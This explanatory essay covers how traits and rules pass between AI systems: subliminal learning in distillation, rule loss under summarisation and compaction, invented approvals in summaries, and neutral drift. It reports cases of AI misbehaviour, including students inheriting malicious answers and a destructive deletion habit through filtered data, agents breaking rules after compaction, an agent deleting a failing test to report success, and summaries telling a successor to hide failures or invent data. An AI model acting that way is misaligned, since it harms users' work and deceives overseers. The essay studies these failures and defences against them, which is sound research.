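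1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by telling it in its system prompt that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls.
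5. They ask the student, in ordinary language, for its favourite animal.

In the owl experiment, one student model learns from number sequences generated by a teacher model instructed to favour owls. A second student learns from the numbers of a model without that instruction, to check whether training on numbers alone changes the answer. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students trained on the owl teacher's numbers named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 per cent. Nature Asia reports that a student trained on number sequences from a badly behaved teacher also gave harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

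### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues support the finding with a mathematical argument, which is short enough to give in outline. Begin with two identical models. Training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, a list with one entry per weight, and the trait is somewhere in that change. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Now train the student for one small step to reduce the squared difference. Its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding up shows whether they point the same way:

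δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move in that direction. This holds for any input, including lists of numbers.

The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because *J* then describes a different network, and a weight change that makes one model love owls has no particular meaning in the other. It also covers only one small training step on the teacher's complete outputs, whereas in the experiments the student takes many steps and is trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled. Nor does it cover a teacher that loves owls because of its system prompt, since that teacher has the same weights as the student and δ is zero.

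*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how a teacher model's trait, such as a love of cats, passes to a student model trained on number sequences the teacher generates. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, the activations, to the next. The researchers recorded the activations with an instruction such as "You love cats" and with a neutral one, then averaged the difference to get a *steering vector*. Adding this vector to the activations of a model without the instruction had nearly the same effect as the instruction, and number sequences from the steered model also passed on the trait. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the student barely picked up the trait.

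The student's activations shifted during training in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Reversing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Students also learned random, meaningless steering vectors, so training seems to copy whatever direction the teacher has moved in. A trait seems to appear only if that direction has a meaning in the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model favour those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

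### Drift along a trait direction

How can a preference for owls leave a trace in numbers? Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the trace with a quantity they call the preference gap. For a prompt *p* and an answer *r*, it is

*G*(*p*, *r*) = log *P*(*r* | owl instruction, *p*) − average of log *P*(*r* | neutral instruction, *p*)

A positive gap means that a model told to love owls is more likely to give that answer. The gap for a single answer can be positive or negative, but the average over the teacher's own answers equals the average KL divergence between its behaviour with the owl instruction and with the neutral ones. The average is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the owl instruction changes the numbers at all.

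A teacher choosing between 3 and 8 might normally pick each half the time, but pick 3 in 60 per cent of cases when given the owl instruction. An answer of 3 then has a gap of log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and an answer of 8 has a gap of log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The average gap is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, about 0.02, but single answers vary around it by about 0.2, so one answer isn't enough to identify the teacher. Over 10,000 answers, the gaps add up to about 200, while the random variation grows to only about 20.

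Liu and colleagues describe training in the same way. The student drifts along the direction that separates "owl" from "neutral", and its total drift is the accumulated signal from the gaps plus all other influences along that direction. If the signal is larger than the other influences, the student moves towards the trait. In their tests, the gap of a single answer only weakly predicted the effect of training on it, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they trained ten students on groups of answers with different average gaps, the correlation between gap and drift after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85.

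The researchers also tested a defence that measures the student's position along the trait direction during training and penalises the student for leaving a narrow band around its starting point. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over several runs.

| Trait | Before training | After ordinary distillation | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
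| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Gives malicious answers | 0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

Results for tigers varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points, which was larger than the average. For malicious answers it was only 2.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the preference for owls transferred noticeably. The defence barely reduced Qwen's accuracy on the main task but lowered Llama's by about 4 points. It requires someone to name the trait in advance, a limitation that *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also notes in earlier prevention methods.

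Liu and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different families. To make the effect more likely to appear, they had each teacher write 40,000 sequences and trained the student on the 10,000 with the highest gap, as measured on the student. The table shows how often the students preferred owls.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
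| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The malicious trait followed the same pattern. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45 per cent of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher, but less than 1 per cent of the time after learning from a Llama or Gemma teacher. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher was asked about a broad range of subjects.

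### How dependable is the effect?

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría therefore repeated the number experiment on models that anyone can download (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The effect held up in Qwen2.5-7B but was weaker in Gemma3-4B. It was almost absent in Ministral-8B, and the researchers don't know why.

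The effect also varied with the trait and the type of training data. Preferences for political figures passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 0.06 per cent of answers after training on neutral numbers and in 78 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour him. But the model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers that loved them. Chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers did. Single digits transmitted them better than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

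Two findings matter for detecting the problem. A simple classifier trained to tell the "panda" sequences from ordinary ones scored only 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. The students also changed in ways unrelated to the favourite animal. Qwen's share of usable answers to questions about animals fell from 99 to about 50 per cent, and its usual tendency to avoid naming a politician weakened.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect depends on a shortcut in training. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ frozen and adds a small correction:

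*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r*, which is the width of the narrow matrices *B* and *A*, limits how complicated the correction can be, and the constant α sets its size. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. A student with few ways to change seems to match the teacher's numbers by adopting the teacher's general leaning, whereas a student with more freedom can learn the numbers without adopting it.

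The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen named wolves in 9 per cent of answers before training. After training at rank 32, it named them in 50 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13 per cent with no system prompt. A preference that appears under one prompt and mostly disappears under another is hardly stable enough to count as a value. This is only partly reassuring, though, because developers use LoRA widely and many users never change a model's default system prompt.

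A favourite animal is also a poor stand-in for a value, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that their traits were simplistic. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always like the thing in question, so the results can't show whether the student has acquired the liking or only the idea of owls, which would also make it mention them more often. A teacher that hated owls might produce a student that names them just as often. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can pass on too. After a teacher was trained to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary task that the student could not do beforehand, the student acquired some of the skill from data unrelated to the task.

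### A habit of deleting files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a habit with more serious consequences, a preference for deleting things. They trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, until it chose deletion in over 80 per cent of similar cases. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as listing a directory or writing a report. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "wipe". The researchers trained the students only on the remaining plans, then gave them ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

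| Test | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a destructive action first, in a plan that nobody carries out | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Irreversibly destroys something, in a simulation where actions take effect | 6.4% | 33.9% |
| Opens a file to everyone, on realistic command-line tasks | 0% | 7.7% |

The last row comes from a separate version of the experiment, in which the teacher had a habit of removing all access restrictions from files. Results again varied widely between students. The three that averaged 35.5 per cent ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent.

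Some of this is a general effect of distillation. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, and its students also changed somewhat. That change disappeared once the agents could investigate a case before acting, but the extra tendency to destroy things remained.

It is less clear that the habit was passed on in the same way as the preference for owls. Plans about files are much more closely related to deletion than random numbers are. A teacher used to drastic action may write plans that skip the usual checks, and a student could learn this from the text without any hidden signal. That would explain why the habit also passed from the Llama teacher to a Qwen student, which would be unexpected given the number experiments. The filter may also have contributed. In the three runs it left 64, 245 and 127 of the 400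 plans, compared with at least 397 for the control teachers. Dang and colleagues warn that such heavy filtering can leave a pattern across the dataset that an auditor who reads one plan at a time will miss.

### What kind of copying error is this?

Distillation can lose a value that the developer wanted to pass on and keep one that the developer tried to filter out. The student model learns a rule such as asking before acting from examples that show it, so the rule weakens when those examples are rare. The student can also pick up a hidden trait from slight changes in how often ordinary answers appear, so deleting the examples that show the trait leaves most of the signal in place. In experiments on small models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's number sequences with artificial ones that kept only part of the original information, and these still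 passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect.

Filtering selects individual transcripts by their wording, but the trait is a property of the whole collection. A trait can also pass to a student that never reads the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, which another model scored, still picked up that model's hidden trait through the scores. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between the scoring model's scores and an ordinary judge's.

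The errors are also not random, unlike those in Eigen's formula. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours and found that students often moved towards related colours as well, sometimes more strongly than towards the teacher's favourite. This resembles the convergent transformation that Acerbi and colleagues describe, in which learners change what they receive in directions set by their own make-up. A developer who tested such a student only for the teacher's favourite might wrongly conclude that nothing had passed on.

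Using a teacher from a different model family blocks most hidden traits in the number experiments. It didn't block the deletion habit, though, and it doesn't restore a rule that the examples never showed. The developer can deal with the missing rule before training by adding deletion cases to the teacher's questions and checking the answers. An unwanted habit may leave nothing recognisable in the data, so the developer has to test the student for it, under several system prompts and on tasks where the student can take actions.

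## What happens to values that are paraphrased, summarised or kept in memory?

Software can copy written principles from one AI system to another character by character, or a model can read them and write its own version. The first method is as exact as copying a weight file, and the same checksums can confirm the copy. Rewriting has no fixed error rate, because the result depends on what the model keeps, shortens or leaves out.

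### Copied text and rewritten text

System prompts and unedited memory files usually reach the model unchanged each time. Handover notes and compaction summaries are newly written, so a rule's chance of surviving intact depends on where it was stored.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after their history is compacted. An agent received a workplace rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did other work until the software compacted its history, and then got a request to break the rule. Chen gave three models the same five rules in different places. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system prompt, which was left uncompacted. It raised the rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came in a user's message, 45 points when it was in a memory entry and 33 points when it was in a tool's output.

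Even exact copying protects only the wording, since the Cursor agent could recite the rule it had broken.

### What a hundred retellings remove

Psychologists study rewriting with *transmission chains*, in which each participant receives only what the previous one produced. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built such chains from a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each step was a new call with no memory of earlier steps. The instruction was always to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text.

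The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers marked 26 pieces of information in it. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, and the article had shrunk to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost information.

The losses depended heavily on the type of information. The half-life in the table is the number of steps it took for half of the information of a given type to disappear.

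| Type of information | Still present after 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place, organisation, sums of money, quantities | 50% or more | more than 100 steps |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 steps |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 steps |

Suppose a principle in an agent's notes reads "Ask before deleting files, because Dana lost a week's work in March, unless they are in the temporary folder." If paraphrasing and summarising affect principles the way they affect news, the reason and the exception are more likely to be lost than the word "files".

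Ghafouri and Ferrara think tentative claims gain certainty along the chain because their hedges disappear first. The library article is weak evidence for this, since the claims themselves disappeared as fast as the hedges. In a second, more direct test, the researchers wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, in tones from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and scored each for certainty from 0 to 10. The scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, but after 100 steps all ten were close to 4.4, so the cautious texts had become more confident and the confident ones more cautious. If rules behave in the same way, "never delete a backup" and "perhaps avoid deleting backups" would both drift towards "generally avoid deleting backups".

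Another starting text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three was still recognisable in the final version. Only 59 per cent of the final versions still mentioned that the choice involves trade-offs, and in many, the disagreement had become a numbered framework.

How much of an argument is kept also depends on what else is in the text. When four arguments about a policy shared one text, the two that people usually find stronger kept 25 per cent of their key content and the two weaker ones kept 14 per cent. Whether an argument was for or against the policy made almost no difference. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34 per cent of its content when it was the only argument in the text and 14 per cent when it appeared with others. A minor principle might therefore disappear much sooner from a long list than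 from a short one.

People may not notice these changes. Readers in the same project rated the versions that had been through the chain as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### Why the losses stop

The chains had about nine of the 26 pieces left at step 20 and still ended with 34 per cent of the information, so the chance of loss must have fallen sharply along the way. If every step had removed the same share, the chains would have lost about 1.1 per cent per step and still had about 21 pieces at step 20. If they had kept losing information at their early rate, they would have ended with almost nothing.

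Part of the explanation is that the most fragile pieces are lost first. Twelve of the 26 were of types with half-lives of one to three steps, and nearly all of those twelve were gone within about ten steps, so the pieces that remained were less fragile on average.

This may not explain everything. One type in the middle group lost half its pieces within seven steps, yet at least a quarter survived to step 100. At a constant rate of loss, only about one in 20,000 would have lasted that long. Some dates may be more likely to survive than others. The text may also have become so short that there was nothing left to cut, so the model passed it on almost unchanged. But being short doesn't preserve everything. The sweetener texts began at 55 to 60 words, about the length at which the library article settled, and their tone still changed a lot.

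The plateau shows that some content can avoid the eventual loss expected in a chain without selection, because its chance of loss drops close to zero. Rules lost before step 20 do not come back, but any still present at that point may last for a very long time.

### Attractors in model-written text

The moderate tone of the sweetener texts looks like an attractor. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had earlier presented a way to measure attractors. They ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, starting from 20 human-written texts. Depending on the chain, the models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

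For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line through the results:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

They then asked where a text would end up if it went through one such chain after another. If *s* is between −1 and 1, the value settles at an attractor, *I* / (1 − *s*), whose strength is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 2 and *s* is 0.5, a text that starts at 10 goes to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, while a text that starts at 0 goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Both approach 4. The starting text has no effect on the result if *s* is 0. There is no attractor if *s* is 1.

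The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the sweetener texts. The gap between the five more cautious texts and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so *s* is about 0.08 and the strength is about 0.92.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination, but their definition counts even a very weak pull, so the differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing it the weakest, which means the starting text mattered less when a model had more freedom. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and fell almost to zero within a few steps. Comparisons between raw models and their post-trained versions showed that post-training can move an attractor or change its strength.

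Attractors also differed between models. Texts tended to become shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. In one test, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. A developer who tests only one rewrite can therefore pick the worse model for a long chain of rewrites.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed on five versions of a post about changing jobs, with emotional intensity from 2.3 to 6.8 on a seven-point scale. All five became calmer, but they did not converge on a single level. They ended between 1.1 and 3.7, depending on the starting version. The second most intense version finished at 1.5, well below the moderate one at 3.2.

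The instruction in *Lost Before Translation* probably contributed to the losses, since asking a model for the important parts tells it to leave out the rest. A model told to preserve meaning would presumably lose less. Tone and length are also only loosely related to values, so tests of whether an agent's rules survive summarisation are more direct evidence.

### What compaction does to rules

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, scattered 20 project constraints through an 88-turn conversation with Claude, stating each one once, in passing, as people do in real projects. Each constraint went against a common default, for example a retry limit of seven instead of three. They then had the model summarise the conversation, do more work, summarise the summary, and repeat. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column divides the summary's space equally among the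 20 constraints, assuming the compression applies to the original 23,000 characters.

| Compactions | Total compression | Constraints kept | Kept if each round lost 9% | Room per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 91% | 128 characters |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 83% | 68 characters |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 75% | 37 characters |

Here the losses got worse after the first round, whereas in the library chains they slowed down. The length limit probably explains the difference. Gemini could stop shortening at any point, but the compaction had to meet a target length. In the first round the model could do this by dropping chatter. Afterwards there was little chatter left, and 37 characters is too short for a sentence like "Use Python 3.11, not 3.12—client's env hasn't upgraded".

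The model used the usual default, such as three retries, without indicating that anything was missing. In a separate test, when the researchers asked for facts that a summary had dropped, the model replied that it didn't have them. A lost constraint is harder to catch because nobody asks about it, and the agent acts as if it had never existed.

One result from that test of facts is hard to believe. The researchers compressed 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters, which would hold only about 54 of them at their original length, and reported that the model could still answer 40 per cent of 20 randomly chosen questions. The constraint results are more plausible, since nine short constraints fit into the third summary. But the check across several models covered only facts, so the figures for constraints come from Claude alone. Zahn and Chana also proposed their own storage system, which kept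 all 20 constraints. This is unsurprising, because it stores each one separately and never summarises it. It is harder to recognise that a passing remark is a constraint worth storing.

Chen's main experiment tested whether seven models from different companies obeyed nine rules. While the rule was still in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent when they had never received a rule. A judge model checked which summaries still contained the rule. The tested models never broke a rule that their summary kept, and broke 38 per cent of those it left out. The length of the conversation alone did not cause the violations. GLM-5.1 obeyed throughout a long uncompressed conversation, broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when Chen removed it from the summary, and obeyed again when he put it back.

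As Chen cut the limit on summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Repeated compaction also led to more violations, with the rate reaching 78 per cent after four rounds.

Chen also had models act on summaries that other models had written. The table shows how often they broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
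|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the failure is caused by the model that writes the summary, not the agent that reads it. There is good evidence that the writer matters, because every agent did much better with GLM's summaries. But the agent that reads the summary also matters, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek after reading the same kind of summary.

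Compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as writing emails only in English, and by 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Attraction theorists would expect the unusual rules to suffer more, but the gap could also arise if the summaries dropped both kinds of rule equally often. A model trained to protect personal data will do so without a reminder, whereas nothing in its training suggests which region a particular company uses for its servers.

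When several agents share a job, a rule can weaken as it passes between them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this *constraint drift* in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In their examples, "do not delete outside auth" (one folder of a program) becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in an agent's memory, and an agent with permission to read a configuration edits it. An agent may also delete a failing test to make success easier to report. In each case the final answer can look compliant, so the researchers argue for checking every step. Their paper is mainly a proposal and doesn't establish how often such drift happens.

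### Rules that nobody gave

A summary can also add a rule. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for summaries containing permissions or restrictions that the record did not support. Small open-weight models did office and coding tasks, each with a hidden list of what the model was allowed to do. Partway through, the model summarised its work, and a new instance of the same model continued from the summary alone.

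Two AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2 per cent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 per cent of those by gpt-oss-20b, and invented approvals in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent respectively. These are minimum figures because the readers saw only summaries that a simple rule-based program had flagged. They are also uncertain because both readers were copies of one model and agreed only moderately with a human reader.

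Many of the false approvals could be traced to a source. In one case, a colleague approved the renaming of a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary kept only the approval. In others, the model treated a remark by someone with no authority as permission. The invented restrictions often followed the agent's own mistakes. For example, the agent asked to publish to the wrong place, the system refused, and the summary recorded that publishing needed approval.

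Chu tested whether the added sentences changed behaviour by restoring each task to the moment of the summary and rerunning the next instance with different information. The table combines two sets of reruns.

| What the next instance received | Cases with a false approval: runs with an unauthorised action | Cases with an invented restriction: runs that asked for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 24 of 120 | 246 of 304 |
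| Summary with the false sentences replaced by filler | 7 of 120 | 231 of 304 |
| Full history, no summary | 0 of 120 | 101 of 304 |

Removing a false approval prevented most of the unauthorised actions, although Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell less, from 17 to 11 of 48. Removing an invented restriction changed little. A test Chu had specified in advance found no significant effect, and a follow-up found a small one that depended on a few tasks. The new instance often still lacked information about where it could publish, so it asked. When Chu rewrote the sentence to state the true permission, the number of runs in which it asked fell to 59 of 304.

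These additions are mutations in the strict sense because the next instance inherits them. Chu also cites an OpenAI report on compaction summaries written during training, some of which contained instructions for the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's.

Omission looks far more common than invention in these experiments, but the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The two kinds of error call for different checks, because someone who compares a summary with a list of known rules will catch a missing rule but may overlook an extra one.

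### How a short text can restore a whole disposition

A new instance that reads a two-sentence summary may behave much like the old one, even in situations the summary doesn't mention. One explanation comes from a model of how people pass on skills they can't put into words.

Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, describe a skill as a set of *facets*, each a choice between two options. A horse rider, for example, may raise or lower the hands, and relax or straighten the back. Some choices go well together and others clash, and the rider can feel the difference. A teacher corrects a few facets, and the learner adjusts the rest until they all fit together.

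In a model of this type, the chance that a learner settles on a particular pattern is proportional to

e^(β × (pairs that fit − pairs that clash))

where β is the learner's sensitivity to clashes. At β = 1, a pattern with two clashes is about 55 times as likely as one with four. If β is close to 0, the learner barely notices clashes and the teacher's few corrections achieve little.

In the main example the skill has 30 facets, which allow about a billion patterns. The teacher fixes only four facets, enough to distinguish 16 patterns, yet about 70 per cent of learners end up with all 30 right. A learner who copied each facet separately would need 98.8 per cent accuracy on each to do as well. The learner gets the other 26 from the way the facets fit together, which teacher and learner share because they have similar bodies and horses.

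Learners who fail are about as likely to differ from the teacher on 20 facets as on three, because one wrong choice makes other wrong choices fit better. Miton and DeDeo compare this to bad habits that reinforce one another.

Two instances of the same AI model have more in common than two human learners, since their weights are identical. If a summary says "work like a cautious systems administrator", the new instance may check for backups, read the logs and ask before deleting anything, although the summary lists none of these habits. The summary brings out a disposition that the weights already support. This account extends a model of human learners to machines and still needs a direct test. A researcher could give the same short summary to the model that wrote it and to an unrelated model, then compare how closely each matches the original instance's behaviour in situations the summary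 doesn't cover.

The existing results partly fit this account. Chen's agents mostly kept to general safety rules after compaction, and Claude filled the gaps in its constraints with ordinary defaults. A short text can restore a value that is typical for the model, but the results also show that the text has to state unusual values, such as a client's preference for seven retries, because a new instance can't infer them from shared background.

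If the account is right, some failures should be large. A new instance might treat "systems administrator" as the important cue, start freeing disk space and adopt a whole set of matching habits. Such a change would at least be easier to notice than a slight loss of caution.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to keep important rules out of the summary and copy them word for word. In what Chen calls *constraint pinning*, the software stores the rule separately and reinserts it after every compaction. In his main experiment this brought violations back to zero in all seven models, while adding about 47 tokens per compaction. It also worked when he placed the relevant rule among 15 others. The agents completed 99 per cent of permitted tasks, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was simply in their context, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

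Pinning requires someone to identify the rule and state it in a sentence. That works for a ban on outside emails but less well for a habit like tact, which nobody has written down. A stored rule can also go out of date. If software had pinned the colleague's approval to rename the folder, it would have kept the permission after he withdrew it. Li and colleagues therefore propose storing each rule with a version number, a scope and an expiry date, and checking the current version before any risky action. A program would block a command that deletes a test file, whatever the agent remembers. This guarantee holds only if every risky action passes through the check and a program can decide whether the rule applies, and there is no simple test for a value such as honesty.

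Another repair is for the software to make every summary from the original record. Suppose each summary keeps a rule 91 per cent of the time. If ten summaries are each made from the one before, the rule has a 39 per cent chance of surviving to the last. If each is made from the original, the chance stays at 91 per cent however many there are. This requires keeping the record on disk, as OpenClaw does, and rereading a long record takes a lot of computation.

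Rereading also can't remove an error that is already in the record. In Chu's early tests, the new instance asked for confirmation in 251 of 256 runs with the original summary and in 179 with the full history. Most of the invented restrictions had begun as a guess in the agent's own reasoning, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval", and the full history contained the guess. Changing the system prompt worked better. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could create such a requirement. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and the agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. This change depends on the rules naming every approval that is needed.

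The agent could also draw on several summaries, just as learning from several people can preserve a tradition when each lesson is unreliable. The benefit depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose each summary keeps a given rule 62 per cent of the time and contains an invented restriction 2.4 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent.

| Method | Chance of keeping the rule | Chance of adopting an invented restriction |
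|---|---|---|
| One summary | 62% | 2.4% |
| Three summaries, accept anything that appears in any of them | 95% | 7.0% |
| Three summaries, accept only what appears in at least two | 68% | 0.2% |

The last column is based on the assumption that an invented restriction counts only if a second summary invents the same one. Accepting everything that appears in any summary protects against omissions but lets in more invented content, while a majority vote does the reverse. Accepting everything is probably better for safety rules, since an unnecessary restriction usually does less harm than a missing one. A majority vote is safer for approvals.

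Summaries written by the same model probably tend to share errors and omissions, and when agents copy one another's notes on a shared wiki, what look like many sources may all come from one. Summaries by different models would probably have fewer omissions in common. But a short text can restore a whole disposition because its writer and reader share background, and an agent that relies on another model's summary loses some of that.

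## Do values still drift among systems that copy exactly?

Exact copying avoids the changes that rewriting introduces, but the mix of values in a population can still drift because chance may decide which systems people copy. If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example keep copying one another at random for long enough, either all of them will ask before deleting files or none will.

### How chance removes variety

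The *neutral copying model* describes this process. In each generation, *N* new systems replace the *N* old ones. Each new system copies the variant of one old system, picked at random. The model is neutral because no variant makes a system more likely to be copied.

A simple measure of variety is the chance, *H*, that two systems picked at random have different variants. Two new systems can differ only if they copied different parents, which has a probability of 1 − 1/*N*, and if those parents differed. Therefore

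next *H* = (1 − 1/*N*) × *H*

With 100 systems, variety shrinks by 1 per cent per generation and halves in about 69 generations, compared with about 693 for 1,000 systems. These are averages, and a single population may lose its variety much faster or more slowly. The formula has no term for copying error, so better copying can't slow the loss.

Chance doesn't favour any variant. If 30 of 100 systems ask before deleting files, every later generation will also contain 30 such systems on average. But the population eventually becomes uniform, with either all 100 systems asking or none, so the average can stay at 30 only if asking takes over in 30 per cent of cases. A variant's probability of taking over therefore equals its starting share. A variant that begins in one of 100 systems has a 1 per cent chance of taking over, whether it is harmful or good. From an even split, 100 systems take about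 140 generations on average to become uniform.

Biologists also use the model to trace ancestry backwards, as in *Evolution of the most recent common ancestor of a population*. Any two of *N* systems have the same parent with probability 1/*N*, so their lineages merge going back in time. All 100 systems descend from a single one that existed, on average, about 200 generations earlier. If every copy was exact, they all have that ancestor's values.

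The relevant *N* is the number of systems that serve as parents, which can be far smaller than the number in use. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with varied notes and restarts all of them every week from the notes of five agents picked at random. Variety falls by a fifth each week and halves in about three weeks. If a fifth of the agents have a useful rule in their notes, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of the five has it and the rule disappears in one week. If a company instead runs 10,000 copies of one weight file, there is no variety in the weights to lose, and drift can act only on what differs between the copies, such as their prompts and notes.

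Selection can overcome drift if it is strong enough. Suppose 10 of 100 systems have a good rule. If the rule gives no advantage, it has a 10 per cent chance of spreading to all of them. By the usual approximation in population genetics, the chance is about 21 per cent if systems with the rule leave 1 per cent more copies, and about 86 per cent if they leave 10 per cent more. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, warns against treating drift and neutrality as the same thing. Drift occurs in any finite population, even when some variants are better, so a small group of people can lose even a useful technology by chance.

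*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same mathematics to public text that models write and later models learn from. In its simplest case, rare words disappear by chance, as rare habits can in distillation. Riis also studied agents that predict each word from the few before it but look several words ahead before publishing. Patterns too long for the word-by-word prediction to capture disappeared when the agents published whatever they generated, but persisted when a standard of quality required them. Riis doesn't claim that large language models follow these simple rules, but the result suggests that a filter protects a rare value only if it rewards that value, rather than passing whatever is already common.

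### What rare mutations change

Mutation puts variety back. Let *m* be the chance that a copy has a variant nobody had before, and let *F* be the chance that two random systems match, which is 1 − *H*. In each generation, shared parents turn a fraction 1/*N* of the mismatched pairs into matching ones. Mutation breaks up about 2*m* of the matching pairs, since either system may change. The gains and losses balance when (1 − *F*)/*N* = 2*mF*, which gives

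*F* ≈ 1 / (1 + 2*Nm*)

Motoo Kimura and James Crow published the genetic version of the formula in 1964. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* gives it with a 4 in place of the 2, because each animal carries two copies of every gene. The table shows the chance that two systems match once gains and losses balance.

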